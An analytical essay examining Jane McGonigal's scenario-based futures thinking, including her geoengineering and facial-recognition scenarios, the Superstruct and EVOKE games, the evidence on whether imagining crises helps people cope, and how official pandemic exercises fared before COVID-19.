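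The threat she described arrived much sooner than she predicted. In January 2023, less than a year after the Ferriss interview, Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. A year later, New Hampshire voters got phone calls from a fake Joe Biden telling them not to vote in the primary.

### The ten-year winter

McGonigal says the last scenario in *Imaginable* is everyone's favourite. In it, the world tries to slow global warming by injecting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight, but overdoes it. As she told it to Harbinger, the planet cools by 20 degrees instead of one, and people have to live through a ten-year winter.

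The technique is a real proposal, which scientists call solar radiation management. McGonigal told Ferriss that delivery devices exist, that scientists are ready to test them, and that the idea has had far too little research. She overstated the restrictions when she said that the United Nations has a moratorium on all geoengineering experiments and treats them like setting off a nuclear weapon. The closest thing to a moratorium is a nonbinding 2010 decision under the UN's biodiversity convention, which exempts small scientific studies.

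The winter itself is close to impossible. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphates cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius, and the effect faded within a few years as the particles fell out of the air. A ten-year winter would require people to keep spraying for years despite the extreme cold. Even if McGonigal meant Fahrenheit, 20 degrees is roughly twice the cooling of the last ice age.

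McGonigal told Harbinger that she asks people to imagine this because picturing themselves adapting to something so strange makes it easier to change ordinary things, such as a career or a habit. She attributed this to new neural pathways but offered no evidence that the skill carries over. She also likes the questions the scenario leads to. When Harbinger joked about buying a villa in Djibouti, where it would still be warm, she pointed out that he might not be allowed to live there, which moved the discussion from weather to migration law.

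With Ferriss, she treated the scenario as practice for a political decision. The questions included who should decide whether to dim the sun, what would happen if one country or company went ahead alone, how anyone could get informed consent from all of humanity, and what the world would owe people who suffered floods as a result. Ferriss doubted that governments that had failed to coordinate over COVID would manage this calmly, and McGonigal agreed. She said geoengineering depends less on optimism about technology than on what she called "socio optimism", the belief that societies can find a way to act.

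These are good questions, but nearly all of them would come up even if the spraying worked as planned. The disaster makes the story memorable but may also put listeners off a technology that McGonigal wants people to investigate. A scenario in which the planet cools by one degree and the rains fail in one country would be duller, but much better practice for the decision.

### Facial recognition and AI

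McGonigal told both Ferriss and Harbinger that the pandemic had accidentally improved facial recognition, because so many people wore masks that companies had to teach their software to recognise a person from the eyes alone. FUTUREPROOF.'s *Forecasting the Future Through Imagination (ft. Jane McGonigal)*, a podcast episode from the week *Imaginable* came out, also lists the technology among its topics. She imagines facial recognition on everyone's phone, so that anybody could point a camera at you and find out your party registration and vaccination history. With Harbinger, she wondered what would happen to social life if nobody was a stranger any more.

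Her five-minute action for this future is to learn "adversarial makeup", coloured shapes around the eyes that are meant to confuse the software. But companies that learned to identify people in masks can presumably learn to identify people in eye makeup too. She argues more convincingly that people will ask why you have triangles on your face, and you can tell them about the cameras.

McGonigal said little about AI beyond fake faces and voices. In March 2022 she told Ferriss that with automation and AI "there's no reason we need to work this much", and that she was already imagining a three-day week as the global norm. Economists have repeatedly predicted that new machines would give people more leisure, she said, but this happens only when employers shorten the week and keep pay the same.

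In an interview with the San Francisco Fed, McGonigal suggested picturing your first ride in a self-driving car, down to the weather and what you are wearing, as an exercise in feeling connected to your future self. She offered no judgement on the cars. She did not discuss AI as such with Carroll. A search found no dated statements from her on AI from 2023 to 2026. In the 2022 interviews, she talked about AI as something that employers, advertisers and politicians use, and gave no view on whether more advanced systems would be dangerous in themselves.

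### Vivid stories and real odds

Harbinger warned that imagining an unlikely event makes it seem probable. He thought he had heard this from McGonigal herself, and she agreed with the point.

Part of the trouble is the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. McGonigal told Harbinger that people read the meat-allergy scenario and write to her a week later, amazed to have found an article about these ticks in their own town. She counts this as a success, because otherwise they would have skimmed past the headline. But the same alertness makes those readers remember more stories about ticks, so the allergy will seem to be spreading even if the number of articles has not changed, which is the distortion Harbinger worries about.

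The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of thinking a detailed story is more likely than a plainer one that it includes. Each added detail also has to be true, so adding details can never make a story more likely. If each detail in a diary entry has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the others are, an entry with five details has about a 33 per cent chance of being entirely right (0.8⁵). An entry with fifteen details, which is McGonigal's target, has less than a 4 per cent chance (0.8¹⁵).

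McGonigal can fairly defend details such as the colour of a truck as props, but "one in ten people" and "20 degrees" are central to her stories. These figures make the stories gripping, but also much less likely.

A plain list of risks avoids most of this, but people may not read it or act on it. Stories attract people a list would not. *Ready for the Future*, an Oregon State University blog post, describes how its writer picked up *Imaginable* for help with a science fiction novel and ended up thinking about the actual future as well.

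As a safeguard, McGonigal suggested to Harbinger a stricter use of the flipping game, in which people reverse their own hopes and expectations and look for evidence against them. She also advised searching for the future of random subjects, such as cake or pets, to avoid seeing only what you were already looking for. Researchers at the Institute for the Future put their signals into a shared database, judge how strong each one is, and sometimes interview the people involved.

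Looking for counter-evidence should help people who are too attached to one future. McGonigal's example was cryptocurrency enthusiasts who were so sure money would be decentralised that they ignored governments' plans for their own digital currencies. But in the same answer, she said those government currencies were "definitely going to happen". In January 2025 the United States banned its federal agencies from issuing one. Looking for counter-evidence gives people a second vivid story to compare with the first, but it doesn't show how likely either is.

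Harbinger said at the end of his show that scenarios need only be plausible, not probable. Plausibility is not enough for someone deciding whether to move house, one of the choices McGonigal hopes scenarios will improve.

She has a better tool for that decision, though she does not present it as a safeguard. In "Welcome Party", a game at the back of *Imaginable*, people decide in advance how many days a year without power, or with dangerously polluted air, would make them leave home. McGonigal told Ferriss that the aim is to avoid staying too long, like the frog that never jumps out of the boiling water. Setting a number also protects people from leaving too early, because they can count the days without power and ignore how frightening the story was.

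## Does rehearsing a crisis prepare people for it?

McGonigal's evidence that imagining a crisis helps people get through it comes mostly from two online games. Superstruct ran for six weeks in autumn 2008 and was set in 2019. EVOKE ran for ten weeks in spring 2010 and was set in 2020. Interviewers often conflate the two, and McGonigal sometimes does too.

### Superstruct

The Institute for the Future's *SUPERSTRUCT* (2008) announced the game as the first of its kind and named its designers as McGonigal and Kathi Vian, a forecaster at the Institute. In the game's story, as retold in the Long Now Foundation's *Against the Clock*, a huge computer simulation has found that humanity will die out in 23 years unless people deal with five "superthreats". These are Quarantine (pandemic disease), Ravenous (a failing food system), Power Struggle (the fight over what replaces oil), Outlaw Planet (threats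 to security and civil rights from information systems) and Generation Exile (refugees and migrants).

Players played themselves, eleven years older. They described their future lives, chose a threat to focus on, and worked with others on "superstructures", new organisations or arrangements that might help. Jamais Cascio, a futurist on the design team, said in Gizmodo's *Join a Mass Experiment in Futurist Speculation with the Game "Superstruct"* that he had expected wish-fulfilment, but that most people thought seriously about what they would be like. One wrote about telling their children that they had 23 years left. In the first days the most popular threat was Outlaw Planet, which Cascio thought the least depressing of the five, so many players were working on something other than the pandemic.

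The Institute for the Future's *Explore the World of Superstruct* puts the number of players at more than 7,000. In 2022, Behavioral Scientist and the healthcare association RISE both put it at nearly 10,000. Many of them wrote little. The institute's *SUPERSTRUCT* results post lists just over 1,000 stories, about one for every seven players by the lower count, along with 500 discussions and 500 superstructures.

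### EVOKE

The World Bank launched the game EVOKE on 3 March 2010, after African universities asked for ways to involve students in real problems (World Bank, 2010). Its story follows a secret network of Africa's best problem-solvers. *A Parallel World for the World Bank* (Waddington, 2013) describes how players read a new comic episode each week and then had three tasks. In the first week they picked a favourite tip from a blog post on innovation, followed a real social entrepreneur online, and wrote about where they would be in 2020 when the network called them. Anyone who finished all ten missions earned a certificate, and the best project proposals won money, mentoring or a trip to Washington.

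Ferriss introduced EVOKE as a simulation with more than 20,000 players. According to the World Bank's *EVOKE Reflections*, 19,324 people registered, 4,693 were active, 223 earned the certificate and 74 submitted projects. Ferriss's figure is therefore close to the number of registrations, but about four times the number of people who took part. Such gaps are common. *Can a Game Save the World?* (mssv, 2010) describes a similar game with 1,764 registered players, of whom only about 250 seemed to be active. The World Bank was pleased with EVOKE's turnout because it had hoped for 700 active players, but Waddington was less impressed that half a million dollars had produced 223 completions.

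### Which game had the pandemic?

McGonigal told Ferriss that EVOKE "started with a respiratory pandemic that started in China", followed by a conspiracy group called Citizen X and then historic wildfires on the American West Coast. Fordham Now's *Jane McGonigal Shares How to See and Shape the Future* adds the collapse of a power grid.

Accounts from the time describe a different opening. eGov AU (2010), an Australian blog, previewed the first challenge as a famine in Japan, and in the comic that Waddington summarises, Tokyo is down to its last month of rice. The ten weekly topics that Waddington lists include food, energy, water, money, empowering women, the resilience of cities and crisis networking. None of the ten is a pandemic, although the opening voice-over includes "pandemic" in a list of problems to tackle. No record found from 2010 mentions Citizen X or the wildfires. They may well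 appear in later episodes of the comic, and would fit the week on crisis networking.

Superstruct's pandemic is much better documented. Engadget's *Superthreats* (2008) reproduces the players' briefing on Respiratory Distress Syndrome, or ReDS. The disease begins in tropical and subtropical regions and spreads to cities such as Stockholm, where more than 15,000 people live with chronic, severe symptoms. RISE describes the 2008 virus as originating in China, which does not match the briefing. ReDS also does not behave much like COVID-19, which most patients got over within weeks.

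Later accounts also differ on which game produced what. McGonigal told Ferriss that players tried wearing masks in 2008, while Samuel (2022), in *How to future-proof your life from pandemics and other threats*, credits this to the 2010 game. Samuel's article attributes one player's email, "I'm not freaking out", to EVOKE, while Behavioral Scientist's attributes it to Superstruct. These may be innocent slips, since the games had overlapping themes, but they link the clearest pandemic scenario to the larger number of players. The surviving records do not show 20,000 people rehearsing a pandemic.

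McGonigal also told Ferriss that the World Economic Forum had just published its first annual report on global threats when her team was choosing scenarios. The first edition came out in 2006, two years before Superstruct. The mistake does not weaken her argument, because experts had been issuing warnings for longer than she remembered.

### Hits, misses and scores

McGonigal told Ferriss that there were five predictions in Superstruct and ten in EVOKE. The five are easy to compare with events.

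| Threat | As described for 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | A chronic, incurable respiratory disease spreads from the tropics | A new respiratory disease appeared in China in December 2019, and most patients recovered |
| Ravenous | The food supply chain is broken and there is civil unrest | No global breakdown in 2019, though food prices reached a record in 2022 |
| Power Struggle | China, Russia and Brazil back biofuel, while the US and Europe push wind and solar | China became the world's largest builder of wind and solar power |
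| Outlaw Planet | Scams, surveillance and too much data | Broadly right |
| Generation Exile | Soaring numbers of refugees and migrants, with climate change as a cause | The number of displaced people nearly doubled between 2008 and 2019, mainly because of war and persecution |

Superstruct could score five out of five if judged generously on its themes, but two at most if the details had to match. EVOKE is harder to score because McGonigal did not list the ten predictions when she gave the number, and a topic such as "empowering women" is not a forecast. Two episodes are specific enough to check, but Tokyo did not run out of rice in 2020, and floods did not bring London to the edge of a cholera epidemic.

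The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent his career trying to remove this kind of leeway. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, who had to give each outcome a probability. A standard score for such forecasts squares the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a pandemic a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. On average the experts did little better than random guessing.

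Tetlock also asked some experts to work through scenarios, and the results raise a problem for McGonigal. The experts rated each future as more likely once they could picture it more easily, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes came to add up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. Working through scenarios can evidently make people less fixed in their expectations but worse at judging probabilities.

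McGonigal replies that the aim is readiness, and that she was only passing on what experts had already said. Her side was already disclaiming prediction in 2008, when Cascio told Gizmodo, "we are not doing prediction, here", and TED is similarly careful in its notes to her 2022 interview. In *Jane McGonigal Wants You to Think Like a Futurist*, McGonigal (2022) still wants forecasts to be plausible and likely enough to be helpful. But a game can be wrong about rice and cholera and still leave its players better able to cope with a pandemic.

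### From foresight to coping

The case for rehearsal then has four premises:

1. The players foresaw how people would really behave in a pandemic.
2. When COVID-19 arrived, former players noticed it sooner and suffered less than other people.
3. Playing the game caused the difference.
4. The benefit carries over to other crises.

Premise 1 is about what organisers can learn from players. It could be true or false regardless of whether the game helped people cope.

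It is also the best supported of the four. McGonigal told Samuel that when her team asked what would make people break quarantine, the most common answer was religious worship. RISE quotes her book, which adds weddings and funerals and, for the young and single, nightclubs and parties. Players who wore masks in public found them uncomfortable and socially awkward, and mothers worried about how they would work if schools closed. In 2020, people did or struggled with all of these things.

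McGonigal gives no counts, though, and some of her examples match what happened less closely than they seem to. She told Ferriss that the mask trial had taught her team that people would not want to wear masks. Many did resist, but in August 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 85 per cent of American adults said they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time. Mothers did leave work in large numbers, but by 2023 the share of American women aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had reached a record high.

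An ordinary survey could also find some of this out. In a study published in 2008, Robert Blendon and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans how they would respond to a severe flu pandemic. Most said they would follow official advice but would find it hard if it put their job or income at risk, and 24 per cent had nobody to look after them if they fell ill. A survey can measure how common such problems are, while a game adds unprompted details, such as the nightclub that opens illegally, which a pollster might not think to ask about.

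### The letters and the follow-up

McGonigal told Ferriss that former players began writing to her in early January 2020, when most people outside China were paying little attention to the outbreak. They said they had been aware of the risk of pandemics ever since the game. Others wrote later that year that they had felt less anxious and depressed than their friends and family.

She calls the feeling behind these letters *pre-recognition*, the sense, when a crisis arrives, of having already seen that it could happen. She theorizes that it makes people feel clever and capable when others feel shock, which lets them skip denial and start preparing. Speaking to Samuel, she compared the process to exposure therapy because people have already felt some of the fear in a safe setting.

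These letters are evidence that some people remembered the game and found it useful, but they came only from people who chose to write. A player who panicked in March 2020, or who had forgotten Superstruct, had no reason to tell McGonigal. Not everyone who wrote that January said how they were coping, either. Fast Company Middle East's *This game designer predicted COVID 10 years ago. Here’s what’s coming next* describes emails from executives, officials and nonprofit leaders asking whether she had once run a pandemic simulation.

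If, say, 5 per cent of people would have noticed the outbreak early without any game, that would include about 235 of EVOKE's 4,693 active players. They could have sent many impressive letters even if playing had no effect.

A proper follow-up could settle this, and McGonigal says she did one. She told Ferriss that she had spent two years "studying all of the people who participated". RISE reports that the result was less shock, faster action and less anxiety. None of these accounts gives the number of people she contacted, the number who replied or the questions she asked, and none mentions a comparison group or a published report. She is very unlikely to have studied all of the participants, since the two games had more than 26,000 registered players combined. The friends and family in the letters provide a rough comparison, but players feel their own anxiety directly and can judge other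 people's only from what those people reveal.

Hindsight is also a problem. Before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher odds than they actually gave to outcomes they believed had happened. A former player might make the same mistake if asked in late 2020 how ready he had felt in January. The letters that arrived in January are much less prone to this error, and dated copies of them would be better evidence than any later survey.

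### Whether the game made the difference

Even if former players did cope better, they were unusual people to begin with. They had volunteered to spend weeks thinking about disasters, and many probably read more about epidemics than their neighbours did, before and after the games. McGonigal described research to the podcaster Mark Divine that suggests another explanation. In the first year of the pandemic, young people who already played games online, especially boys, seemed to have better mental health because they were used to meeting their friends there. Players of Superstruct and EVOKE may have had the same advantage whether or not they had imagined a quarantine.

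EVOKE offered a way to check whether rehearsal helps. Of the 19,324 people who registered, 14,631 never became active. They had been interested enough to sign up, so comparing the active players with them would be fairer than comparing the players with the general public. A researcher could have learned a good deal by sending both groups the same questions early in 2020, though the active players might have been more energetic to begin with.

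The World Bank commissioned an independent evaluation in 2010, for which the Natoma Group collected more than 500 survey responses and interviewed 15 people. In the preliminary findings, published in the second part of the World Bank's *EVOKE Reflections*, players reported that the game had strongly affected their ideas about global and local challenges but had done less for their self-confidence. The evaluators asked about learning and innovation, the game's stated goals, and had no reason to ask how people would cope with a pandemic ten years later. The finding on self-confidence is still relevant, because pre-recognition should make people more confident.

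There is better evidence that some kinds of rehearsal work. Stress inoculation training teaches people coping skills and then has them practise under gradually increasing pressure. In 1996 Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of the training, with 1,837 participants, and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance. A closer case is a trial in Haiti, where Leah James, Courtney Welton-Mitchell and colleagues randomly assigned people in communities hit by earthquakes and floods to take a three-day course either straight away or later. The course combined disaster preparation with mental health support. Those who took it prepared more and had fewer symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress. McGonigal could fairly cite both as support for the general idea, but the participants practised skills with an instructor over hours or days, which is very different from writing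 a diary entry alone.

### The five-minute study

McGonigal also claims that much less rehearsal is enough. She told Ferriss that a study in her book showed five minutes of vivid imagination could overcome normalcy bias. She then promised that anyone who spent five minutes imagining the meat allergy would notice change faster over the next decade.

McGonigal named no researchers when she made the claim, and gave no sample size, comparison group or measure, so the study is hard to trace. If it found that people rated a disaster as more likely after picturing it for five minutes, that would fit the experiment by Sherman and colleagues on imagining an illness. But to show that people had overcome a bias, the researchers would need to know the true risk and find that people's estimates had moved closer to it. To support the promise about the next decade, they would have to wait and see whether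 those people noticed anything sooner, because a rating taken a few minutes after the exercise can't show that.

### When officials rehearse

McGonigal's largest inference is that rehearsing one crisis prepares people for others. She told RISE that the games made people more flexible and resilient in general, and she writes in the book that futures thinking reduces anxiety and depression. Her players' letters can't show these broader benefits because they concern a pandemic that followed a game about a pandemic. Several governments and institutions also rehearsed a pandemic shortly before a real one, and the rehearsals often failed to prepare them even for the same kind of crisis.

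From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which travellers bring a new flu home from China and 586,000 Americans die. Officials from 12 states took part. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, shortages of protective equipment and disagreement about closing schools. All of these problems recurred within six months. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held Event 201 in New York, presenting fifteen leaders from business, government and public health with a fictional coronavirus that kills 65 million people. The organisers published their recommendations in January 2020, when the real virus was already spreading. Urban Outbreak, a war game held in autumn 2019, dealt with a deadly pathogen in a crowded city. Fortune (2020) concluded in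 March that "We weren't— and still aren't—ready."

South Korea's rehearsal went better. On 17 December 2019, its disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about a family returning from China with an unexplained pneumonia. Reuters later reported that the experts involved had worked out a way to identify an unknown coronavirus, which saved them time when they needed a test a few weeks later. They were lucky in their choice of scenario, but they were also rehearsing work they would do themselves. The American participants in Crimson Contagion had identified their problems accurately but then needed money and decisions from others.

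A public scenario can sometimes prompt an agency to act, too. futuryst (2020), a blog by one of Superstruct's game masters, describes how a staged pandemic in Honolulu's Chinatown caught the attention of Hawaii's health department. A year later, the department had won a federal grant to develop the idea.

McGonigal told Samuel that official simulations tend to fail because nobody in the room has the authority to act on them, which is a sensible explanation of why Crimson Contagion changed so little. She thinks that if enough ordinary people rehearse a crisis, they will demand preparation and give politicians permission to pay for it, but she called this idea "very optimistic". It assumes that simulations could grow from 20,000 people to 200,000 or 2 million, and she knew of no significant source of funding for that. A simulation with 2 million active players would have more than 400 times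 as many as EVOKE had.
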